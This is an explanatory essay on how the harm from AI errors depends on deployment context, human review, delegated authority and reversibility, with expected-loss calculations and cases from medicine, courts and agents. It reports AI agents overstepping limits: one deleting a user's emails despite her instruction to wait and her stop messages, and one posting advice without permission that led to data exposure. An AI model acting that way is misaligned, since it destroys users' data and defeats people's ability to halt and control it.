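# How the consequences of AI output errors depend on deployment context, human checking and reversibility

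## Why does the same AI mistake matter more in some uses than in others?

AI systems that write text, score applications or operate software sometimes make mistakes. The consequences of a mistake depend partly on the mistake itself, and also on where the output goes, who looks at it first, what the system may do by itself and whether anyone can correct the result. An *output error* is an AI output that is false, incomplete or unsuitable for its use, including a wrong action. The *deployment context* is how people use an output, together with the people, systems and rules around that use. The errors discussed here are accidental, and deliberate misuse and attacks are a separate subject.

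Take a language model (software that generates text) that drops the word "not" when it summarises a document.

An AI error in a private note does very little harm. Suppose someone has an AI summarize an email thread for her own use, and it turns "we are not moving the meeting" into "we are moving the meeting". She remembers the thread or reopens it, and loses a few seconds. In an internal ticket, the same kind of error wastes someone else's time. An engineer reports that a fault does not affect the payment page, the AI summary reverses this, and a colleague spends an hour testing the page before asking the engineer.

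A customer usually cannot check the reply they receive from a company. If the reply wrongly describes sale items as refundable, the customer may buy one for that reason. The company then has to honour the promise or argue about it, and if the same faulty summary feeds every reply, the company faces this problem with many customers.

If an AI drops the word "not" from "The patient should not restart warfarin before the clinic visit" in a hospital discharge summary, a family doctor could restart the blood thinner in someone who has just had a bleed. If the same error changes "did not default" to "did default" on a credit file, a lender could reject the applicant, who may learn the reason weeks later or never. If the flat they wanted has been sold to another buyer by then, correcting the file will not get it back.

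In the sixth use, nobody reads the sentence. An administrator writes "do not delete accounts with open orders", a summary of the request reaches an AI system with access to the company's database, and the system deletes the accounts with open orders. The deletion could cause a brief disruption or lasting damage, depending mostly on whether the company kept a recent backup.

These six cases are invented, but real cases are similar. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, about AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and a patient was left believing they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation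 from research by Sebastian Fox and colleagues. The clinician suggested a thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead, but the AI note recorded that the splint had been applied.

A case similar to the database one occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an *agent* (an AI system with tools that let it act) to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduced, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to save space, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent started deleting emails and continued despite the stop messages she sent from her phone, until she ran to the computer. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's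 *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

How often models miss a negation depends a lot on the task. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions, one plain and one negated, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it repeated that answer to the negated one in 37 to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Summarising a document is a different task from answering such questions, though, and in translation, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models preserved negation almost perfectly for most languages.

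The measurement closest to the example is older. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 consultation notes that GPT-4 had written. They classed 56 sentences as negation errors, the kind that contradict what someone said in the consultation. That is about one sentence in 230, which sounds rare, but it works out at roughly one for every eight notes. (The figure averages over 18 set-ups, some much worse than others, and newer models may well do better.)

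### The chain from error to repair

All of these cases follow the same steps. The AI system makes an error, which someone may catch. If nobody does, the output *takes effect*, meaning that a person relies on it or it changes something outside the AI system. Someone may notice the error later, and may or may not be able to repair the damage.

People can check an AI output before or after it takes effect. *Review before effect* happens while someone can still stop a wrong output. For example, NHS England requires staff to check an AI scribe's notes before adding anything to a patient's record. The *catch rate* of such a review is the share of wrong outputs it stops. *Review after effect* happens once somebody has used the output, through audits, complaints and appeals. It can limit the harm but can no longer prevent all of it.

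The *time to discovery* is the time between a wrong output taking effect and someone noticing the error. When it is long, the error is often copied more and used in more decisions, which increases its *reach*, the number of people, records or systems it affects. Repair can take the form of *restoration*, which returns what changed to its exact earlier state, as when an administrator recovers deleted rows from a backup. If the effect can't be undone, the remedy is *compensation*, such as a refund. The *residue* is the harm that remains after restoration and compensation.

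Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy London man in his mid-20s who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, an AI tool called Annie, which summarises incoming documents for doctors' practices, produced a false record saying that he had type 2 diabetes and probably angina, along with a list of medicines. It gave the hospital's location as "Health City". A member of staff spotted the mistake and worked on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The man was then invited to a diabetic eye screening, apparently because of the false record. He worried briefly, then put it down to an administrative error. The next day, a nurse taking a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and together they found the AI summary.

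The reviewer in that practice saw the error but did not stop it, so the check still failed. A catch rate counts only the wrong outputs that a check stops. The resulting harm was small, perhaps an evening's unease and some staff time, but that owed much to luck. A health service employee told Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might not have known anything was wrong, and Healthwatch England warned that scribe errors may stay in the record if the patient does not catch them.

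### Frequency, severity, authority and reversibility

Four things vary separately, though they are easily confused: how often a system errs, how bad an error is, how much the system is allowed to do on its own, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

*Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of error frequency when two models do the same job. Models answered simulated patients' questions about preparing for the procedure. Medically trained raters called an error harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a medication or fasting rule, or lead to a cancellation. Mistral Large made 114 errors across 251 answers, and GPT-4.1 made 28 across 250. The harmful share was fairly similar (32.5% and 39.3%), and both models could only give advice.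 Mistral Large therefore made more harmful errors than GPT-4.1 (37 against 11) mainly because it was wrong more often.

In the same experiment, OpenAI's o3 model made only 17 errors across 231 answers, compared with 28 for GPT-4.1, but each model made 11 harmful errors. A buyer comparing only accuracy scores could miss that o3 made just as many harmful errors. Seventeen errors are too few to reliably estimate the share that are harmful, and all of these models are now old, but any model could make fewer errors than another without making fewer harmful ones.

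Not every error in a serious setting is serious. When *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* graded scribe errors by potential harm, one system averaged 25.2 low-harm errors per case and 0.2 in the moderate-to-fatal range, none of them potentially severe or fatal. But a single wrong word can matter. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* records a summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" instead of "moderate", which could push a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

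*Delegated authority* is what an AI system may do without asking a person first. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, give the example of a support assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but may not issue the refund without a separate check. Suppose the assistant misreads the refund policy equally often, and for the same sums, whether or not it may issue refunds itself. If it may only draft, the misreading produces a paragraph that a clerk can delete, but if it may issue refunds, the misreading moves money. Yue's case is more complicated because she withheld permission to delete only through an instruction, while the agent's access to the mailbox allowed deletion all along. Once that instruction was lost, the limit no longer applied.

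Whether an AI system's mistake can be undone can depend on earlier decisions made outside the system, such as whether to keep backups. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a failure from a Microsoft catalogue in which a user asks an agent to "get rid of" one record and the agent deletes the whole database table. With the same agent, permissions and mistake, staff can restore nearly all of the table if the company backed it up a minute earlier, but the records may be lost permanently if there is no backup.

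### Misinforming a reader and changing something directly

In the first five uses of the dropped "not", the error has its effect through a person who reads it. The database case involves no reader, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian build much of their argument on that difference. They call a chatbot's failure informational because the model gives wrong advice or invents a fact. They call an agent's failure operational because the agent makes *tool calls* (single uses of a tool, such as one file edit or one database command), and the effects outlast the conversation. Wrong information does damage only if a person believes it and either acts on it or is hurt by believing it, like the patient with the misread test result, whereas an error in a tool call can do damage without anyone believing it.

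This seems right as a description of how harm happens. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian go further and describe informational failures as "visible and recoverable", because the user reads the output, notices the error and discards it before anything outside has changed. That description fits the private note but fits the discharge summary poorly, because a fluent sentence with a missing "not" looks like any other sentence, and the reader may never see the source.

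An incident at Meta in 2026 complicates the distinction in another way. An engineer used an AI agent to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent posted a wrong answer without permission, and an employee acted on it. For about two hours, engineers had access to large amounts of sensitive data that they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled" (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026).

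The agent's only action was to post, and the post itself exposed nothing. The harm came from advice, which makes this an informational failure, but it unfolded much as a bad command to a *live system* (one that real users or customers depend on) would have. A person who carries out a machine's answer immediately provides little check on it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, makes this more likely.

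So the form of the output is an unreliable guide to the danger. People can review text before it takes effect, but they may not. A tool call takes effect without review by default, but a designer can make it wait for approval. A refund command held in a queue until a clerk reviews it is closer to a draft than the Meta forum post turned out to be.

### Benchmark error rates and risk

A benchmark error rate measures how often a model fails, but risk also depends on what the model is used for. Abbas and colleagues illustrate this with three requests to one assistant: rewrite a meeting note, look up a supplier's current return policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. A benchmark can count all three equally. But if the assistant gets the note wrong, the user rewrites a sentence, while an error in the account action may result in a transaction that nobody authorised. A single accuracy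 figure averages over this difference, whereas expected loss weights each failure's probability by how much harm it would do.

How often each kind of request occurs also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* points out that a 1% failure rate has a very different overall effect in a rare category than in a common one. In a million requests, a category that accounts for one request in 10,000 would produce one failure at that rate, while a category that accounts for one in ten would produce 1,000.

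Researchers have mostly measured models' errors rather than the consequences of those errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed the harm that errors could do to patients.

A model's error rate can also change between testing and use. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that models stayed cautious about cause and effect in 91.7 to 100% of cases when the question had an academic framing, but were much less cautious when the user wanted practical advice. A company that runs an advice service therefore has to measure its error rate on the questions its own customers ask, rather than take it from an exam-style benchmark.

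## How can the expected loss from AI errors be worked out?

Once a company knows how often an AI system makes errors in the company's own work, it can estimate the *expected loss*, which is what those errors will cost on average.

### Building the formula

Suppose an AI system produces *n* outputs and a share *p* of them are wrong, which makes *np* wrong outputs. Reviewers catch a share *d* of these, so *np*(1 − *d*) take effect. Each one that takes effect costs *L* on average, counting everyone it reaches. Review costs *r* per output, whether the output is right or wrong. Altogether:

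expected cost = *n*[*r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*]

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, splits expected loss in much the same way: the probability of a failure, times the probability that it leads to harm once the safeguards have acted, times the average severity of that harm. Each factor needs its own evidence. A benchmark can help with *p*, but *d* has to come from tests of the safeguards themselves, for example by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers stop. *L* depends on what happens after an error gets through:

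*L* = (harm per hour × hours until the repair is complete) + repair cost + residue

The hours run from when the output takes effect until the error is repaired, so they include the time it takes to discover the error. Treating the harm per hour as constant is a simplification, because an error that people keep copying does more harm each day.

In an invented example, a system produces 1,000 outputs, 2% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones at a cost of $3 per output reviewed. Of the 20 wrong outputs, reviewers catch 12 and miss 8. The cost of those 8 depends on how the outputs are used. All the prices below are also invented.

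| Use | Harm per hour × hours | Repair cost | Residue | *L* | Cost of 8 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private draft | $0 | $1 | $0 | $1 | $8 |
| Refund wrongly promised to a customer | $0 | $110 | $10 | $120 | $960 |
| Database deleted, fresh backup | $2,000 × 3 | $1,000 | $0 | $7,000 | $56,000 |
| Database deleted, no backup | $2,000 × 48 | $54,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $2,400,000 |

The error rate and the catch rate are the same in every row. The backup alone cuts the cost of a deletion by a factor of more than 40, because it shortens the outage, makes the repair cheaper and leaves no residual loss.

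Some losses don't belong in a table like this. Srivastava keeps harms such as injury or loss of dignity separate from financial ones, and does not let a business benefit offset an outcome that the organisation has prohibited outright.

### When review pays for itself

Reviewing every output costs *nr* and prevents losses of *npdL*, so review saves money only when *L* is greater than *r*/(*pd*). In the example, the break-even loss is $3 / (0.02 × 0.6) = $250. Reviewing the private drafts would cost $3,000 and save $12. Reviewing the refund promises would save $1,440, which is less than the review would cost. For the databases, review would save $84,000 even with a fresh backup.

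A company can also decide whether to review each output individually. Reviewing an output is worth the cost when its chance of being wrong is greater than *r*/(*dL*). For a refund promise the threshold is about 4.2%, so it could make sense to review only the replies with the lowest confidence scores, provided those scores are reliable. For a command that could delete a database, the threshold is about 1 in 1,400 with a backup and 1 in 60,000 without one. For a private draft it is 500%, so no draft is worth paying someone $3 to check.

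Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves an equivalent rule, using the error rate that remains after review in place of the catch rate. One consequence is that a single confidence threshold will not suit every field in a document: a wrong date may be a nuisance in a search index and very costly when it sets a filing deadline. (The paper is theoretical and does not test the rule on data.)

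The break-even point depends on the ratio of *L* to *r*. In the example, reviewing outputs breaks even when an error costs about 83 times as much as a review. *DATUM* (2026) varied this ratio from 1 to 200 for a system that reasons about spatial data. Its method was cheaper than having people review everything when the ratio was low, but lost that advantage as the ratio rose.

When estimating what review saves, *L* should be the average loss from the errors that reviewers catch, which can differ from the average across all errors. Suppose that, of the 20 wrong outputs, 12 contain obvious mistakes that would cost $10 each and 8 contain subtle ones that would cost $610 each. The average loss is $250, so a $3,000 review that catches 12 errors appears to break even. But if those 12 are the obvious mistakes, the review saves only $120.

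Review helps only if the reviewer can also do something about the error. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore argues that the outputs most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth reviewing. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to agents, intervening only when they expect this to save more than it costs. On 1,000 records of coding agents at work, this kind of control cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The agents' actions were real, but the losses came from fixed rules for pricing each action, because insurers do not yet have a claims history to use instead.

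Deciding whether to use AI at all also requires a comparison with people working unaided, who take time and make mistakes too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, makes this comparison using a *break-even defect cost*: the time saved per task divided by the extra errors let through per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Lijo applies this to an earlier experiment in which consultants did a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished in 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but the share who got the right answer was 60.0% rather than 84.5%. The break-even defect cost was about 47 minutes, and a wrong answer to a client would often take longer than that to correct.

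### How a better model can coincide with more harm

Suppose the company in the invented example buys a better model, and *p* falls from 2% to 0.2%. The reviewers now see very few errors and relax, so *d* falls from 60% to 10%. Because the system works so well, the company uses it ten times as much. Of 10,000 outputs, 20 are wrong. The reviewers catch 2 of these and 18 get through, compared with 8 before.

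The share of outputs that are wrong and get through has fallen from 0.8% to 0.18%, so each output is safer than before. The tenfold growth in volume cancels the tenfold fall in the error rate, so 8 errors would still have got through if the reviewers had kept catching 60%. The other 10 get through because the reviewers now catch a smaller share. If the company still pays $3 per review, it now spends $30,000 to stop two errors.

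Reviewers are sometimes right to check less carefully as an AI improves. At an error rate of 0.2%, even reviewers who catch 60% of errors are worth paying only when an error costs more than $2,500. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer who knows the true error rate checks until another minute would not be worthwhile. As the AI improves, this reviewer spends less time checking, but the share of errors in the finished work stays the same until the AI is accurate enough for checking to stop altogether. Up to that point, a better AI only makes the work faster, so the number of errors grows in proportion to the volume of work.

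The result assumes that some chance of missing an error remains however long the reviewer searches. The result did not appear in Lijo's own experiment, where an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs written by another AI. The reviewer mostly checked either everything or nothing, and it found every error when it checked everything.

The experiment does show that misplaced trust can let errors through. Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the reviewer knew this rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer was a single AI model following stated times, so this is weak evidence about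 people, who may trust a system for other reasons.

A company needs to know *p* before it can safely relax its checks, and a short run of clean results is not enough to establish it. By the standard calculation, which Lonkar gives, a company needs about 2,995 independent checks without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For the 0.2% in the example, it needs about 1,500. Checks on similar documents provide less evidence, because invoices from one supplier's template are likely to be right or wrong together.

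Some evidence suggests that total harm has grown while systems have improved. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of usage grew about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents roughly quadrupled, but incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The incident index includes misuse as well as accidents, and Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

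### Where averages mislead

When very large losses are rare, a company's records can understate the average loss. Suppose 999 errors in every 1,000 cost $100 and the other one costs $1 million. The true average is about $1,100. A company that lets through 8 errors a month would have a million-dollar error about once in ten years, and until the first one it would estimate *L* at $100 from its records. If the break-even loss were $250, it would then drop a review that is well worth having.

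Some distributions of losses have no finite average, so more data does not help to estimate it. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the example of the Pareto distribution, which insurers use for large losses. When its shape parameter is below 1, very large losses are common enough to make the expected value infinite. Nobody has shown that AI losses behave like this, but Trout and colleagues argue that the worst incidents are getting worse even as the rate falls, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits more recently.

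When there is no long record of an AI system's losses, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from the losses of a similar process without AI, then adding a small probability of an extreme failure. But experts have to guess that probability, and the guess can determine the estimate. Srivastava's alternative is to describe a severe but plausible event and work out whether the organisation could withstand it, which requires no probability. For example, a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost its customer database has a good reason to keep backups, even if the expected loss is small.

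Averaging across different kinds of error can also hide a serious weakness. Lonkar proves that any weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on the most important measure. For example, if ten measures are weighted equally, a system that is perfect on nine but always wrong about whether a payment is a debit or a credit scores 90%, and ranks above a system that scores 85% on all ten. Lonkar proposes setting a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, so that a good overall score cannot make up for exceeding it.

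A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a miss. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a doctor and an AI system that each screen for skin cancer with 90% accuracy but make different mistakes. If either one flagging a mole is enough to order a biopsy, total errors rise because the false alarms add up. But fewer cancers go undetected, and an unnecessary biopsy of a mole does far less harm than a missed cancer. Breast screening is a harder case because the biopsies are more invasive and painful.

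The formula needs a separate *p* and *L* for each kind of error. If an unnecessary biopsy costs $300 and a missed cancer costs $100,000 (both invented figures), a process with 95 false alarms and 5 misses costs $528,500. A process with 180 false alarms and 1 miss costs only $154,000, although it makes almost twice as many errors.

Checks also produce false alarms, which matter more as errors become rarer. If the reviewers in the first example also flag 5% of the correct outputs, they raise 49 false alarms while catching 12 errors. If the error rate were 0.2%, the same reviewers would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000 outputs and catch about one error. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests tools for spotting false citations, finds that, because of false alarms, checking with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, such as where false citations are common or where a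 person reviews the flags afterwards.

**Errors repeated across users.** If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10,000 this year, their expected total loss is $100,000, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are unrelated, about 10 companies will have a loss, and there will almost never be more than 20. If all the companies use the same model and the same fault affects them all, there is a 99% chance that nobody loses anything and a 1% chance that they lose $10 million together. The difference may not matter much to a single company, but an insurer that covers all 1,000 needs far more money in reserve when the fault is shared. Xu and colleagues show mathematically that adding more customers never removes this kind of risk. Trout and colleagues report that three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments, so the concern is realistic.

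If a second check also catches 60% of errors and the two checks fail independently, 40% of 40%, or 16%, of the errors get through. That is about 3 of the 20 wrong outputs, instead of 8 with one check. If the second check misses exactly what the first one missed, all 8 still get through, and the company has paid for review twice. If their misses never overlap, none get through. Without evidence about the overlap, the two catch rates show only that between 0 and 8 errors will get through. Srivastava recommends using this range unless tests show that the checks are independent.

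Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern), compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

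However, these studies compare models that answer questions rather than check someone else's work. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is closer to the case of two checks, because it compares which errors different AI reviewers detect in scientific papers. The errors detected by two of the best reviewers had a correlation of only 0.27, and almost no correlation for errors in citations and numbers. One reviewer was a team of specialised agents and the other was a coding agent with structured instructions, so checks built in different ways seem to be able to complement each other. A company can test whether a particular pair does so by giving both checks the same planted errors.

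### The value of waiting before an irreversible action

The formula assumes that each decision is made now, with present knowledge. Often the decision can wait until more is known, and for irreversible actions this can change the answer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about developing natural land, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made it about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Once the forest is gone, later information about its value is useless. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

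In an invented example, an agent proposes deleting 500 dormant customer accounts, which would save $1,000 in licence fees this month and $9,000 over the following year. There is a 20% chance that the company will later need the accounts for a legal dispute, in which case losing them would cost $40,000. The legal department will know in a month whether the accounts are needed.

Deleting now has an expected value of $1,000 + $9,000 − 20% × $40,000, which is $2,000. Keeping the accounts for good is worth $0, so deleting is the better of these two choices. But the company can also wait for the legal department. It gives up this month's $1,000, then deletes the accounts if they turn out not to matter (an 80% chance of saving $9,000) and keeps them otherwise. Waiting is worth $7,200, which is $5,200 more than deleting now. Economists call this gain the *quasi-option value*.

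Someone who waits for more information can pick the best option for whatever they learn, while someone who decides now has to pick the option that is best on average. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the expected payoff from waiting is never lower, and that the same mathematics describes a firm's option to postpone an investment. Postponing is worthwhile only if this advantage covers what the firm gives up in the meantime.

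The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that the decision rule in these models still uses expected values. The mistake is to leave waiting out of an AI system's choices, and a designer can add it. *Metis AI* (2026) considers this a fundamental problem for systems that maximise expected value, because they treat a decision as a single calculation, but that seems too strong.

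Waiting has this value only if useful information will arrive in time. If the legal department were never going to answer, deleting a month later would be worth $1,000 instead of $2,000, with no benefit from the delay. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) similarly proves that an AI planner's plan to change course later helps only if the new information comes before the irreversible outcome.

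Acting at once can be better than waiting if the action can be reversed. Suppose the company has a backup and could restore the accounts for $500, and nobody will need them this month. Deleting now and restoring if necessary is worth $8,100, more than waiting, because the company gets the first month's saving and can still act on the legal department's answer.

The main objection is that delay also has costs. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by waiting. In the example without a backup, the company should wait unless deleting the accounts this month would save more than $6,200, in which case it should delete them and accept the risk.

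Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that postponing action on climate change avoids unrecoverable spending but lets warming and its damage increase. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a simple version of this trade-off, in which waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and acting early is best if learning is slow and the danger of a tipping point is growing fast. An AI agent might face a similar choice if a database is leaking customer records. Cutting off access could interrupt the business, but waiting for approval exposes more people.

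It may also be possible to learn without committing fully. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that a small pilot costs something but teaches a company adopting AI how the technology would work in its own business, which it wouldn't learn by waiting, though waiting would keep its options open. The company with the dormant accounts could disable a few of them for a month and see whether anyone complains.

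For many agent actions, the delay lasts only until someone approves the request. In the example, a ten-minute delay costs about 23 cents in licence fees, plus the approver's time. That is very little compared with a possible $40,000 loss, but the delay only helps avoid that loss if the approver uses it to find out whether anyone needs the accounts.

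## What happens to errors in private drafts and internal work?

A private draft is usually the safest place for an AI error, because it has only one reader, who often knows the subject, and it has no effect until she uses it. If she misses a mistake at first, she has another chance to notice it when she uses the text.

Errors in a draft are more likely to cause harm when the reader cannot judge it. The same person might ask about a tax rule or a court deadline she has never dealt with, and have nothing to compare the answer with. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which tests ways of detecting invented legal citations, describes this problem for people who go to court without a lawyer. They may gain the most from AI help but are the least able to spot an invented case, because they have no access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make cases up.

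A reader who acts on an answer at once, like the employee at Meta, also loses the chance to reconsider it. If the assistant can run commands, it could delete the reader's personal files before anyone else is involved.

### How errors leave the draft

Most errors in drafts cause harm later, when someone reuses the text. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, told Accounting Today's *Humans* that about 95% of the AI errors he has seen are small fabrications that a user copied and pasted without reviewing. This is one person's impression, but it is consistent with the cases below.

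The person who made the draft knows that an AI wrote it and which parts she has checked. Once she pastes it into a report, the next reader sees only finished text under a colleague's name. A meeting summary can also become the official record this way. The people who attended could have corrected it from memory, but a year later its readers are people who weren't there and have only the summary to go by.

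Each later reader also has some reason to assume that someone earlier checked the text. Suppose three colleagues read a report in turn. Any of them would catch a wrong figure 60% of the time if she checked properly, but each relies on the others and checks only one report in five. Each then catches 12% of the wrong figures, and 68% get past all three. A single colleague who knew that nobody else was checking, and so checked every report, would let through 40%. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that the three decide independently when to check.)

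An error that reaches a company's accounts can spread further. Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino told Accounting Today that an AI system trained on past mistakes could repeat a misclassification thousands of times, where a person might make it once in a month. She also described a medical organisation whose purchasing system misread a unit and was about to order 20 cases of gloves instead of 20 boxes. A manual review caught the mistake before the order went out.

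### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings are the best-documented example of a draft error entering a public record, because judges write down what went wrong. Typically, someone asks a chatbot for earlier rulings that support an argument, pastes the faulty answer into a document and files it. The judge and the opposing side then have to spend time dealing with the error.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly for persisting instead of correcting the record. This account comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court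 found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had identified 2,334 such cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases now seems to be falling. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200, although some decisions may reach him late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and he does not think invented citations are a major problem overall.

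He may be right, but we can't tell from the database. It leaves out every invented citation that no judge noticed or thought worth discussing, and nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. A falling count could also mean that judges have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists who searched published judgments in England and Wales found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up.

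Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, but these figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees.

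Lawyers who hide the problem tend to fare worse. A Colorado lawyer found the invented cases before a hearing, told nobody and then blamed an intern. The lawyer received a suspension of a year and a day, and served 90 days of it. In a 2026 case, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

There are no statistics on who usually finds the errors, but opposing lawyers often do, as in *Mata*. They are paid to look for weaknesses in the other side's argument, so they provide a strong check on errors that have already taken effect. Scientific papers have no such opponent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only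 a fraction of them.

### When the error is in the judge's order

In July 2025, US District Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case, attributed phrases to the law that were not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the case record. The judge later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was placed on the court's public docket by mistake, without the usual review. The 5th Circuit later reassigned the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

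The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, but it still cited a case that does not exist. He later issued a longer-lasting injunction against the law. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled the injunction and gave the case to another judge, citing both the invented material and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court rulings. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

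The errors were discovered very quickly, but repairing them took 15 months, and substantial effects remained. The teachers, students and other plaintiffs who had won the injunction lost it partly because of mistakes they had no part in. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

### Why people miss errors that are easy to check

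An invented court case is one of the easiest AI errors to detect. A lawyer can look up the citation to see whether the case exists, which takes no legal judgement. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free service for this, and since 2024 software developers have been able to use it to check every citation in a document against a collection that now holds more than 18 million citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the service.

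Checking a citation is cheap. Suppose a lookup takes two minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $10, and an invented citation that gets through leads to a $3,000 fine. If the lookup always works, checking pays for itself as long as more than one citation in 300 is invented. The time and hourly rate are made up, and many invented citations will go unpunished, but a lost case could cost far more than the fine.

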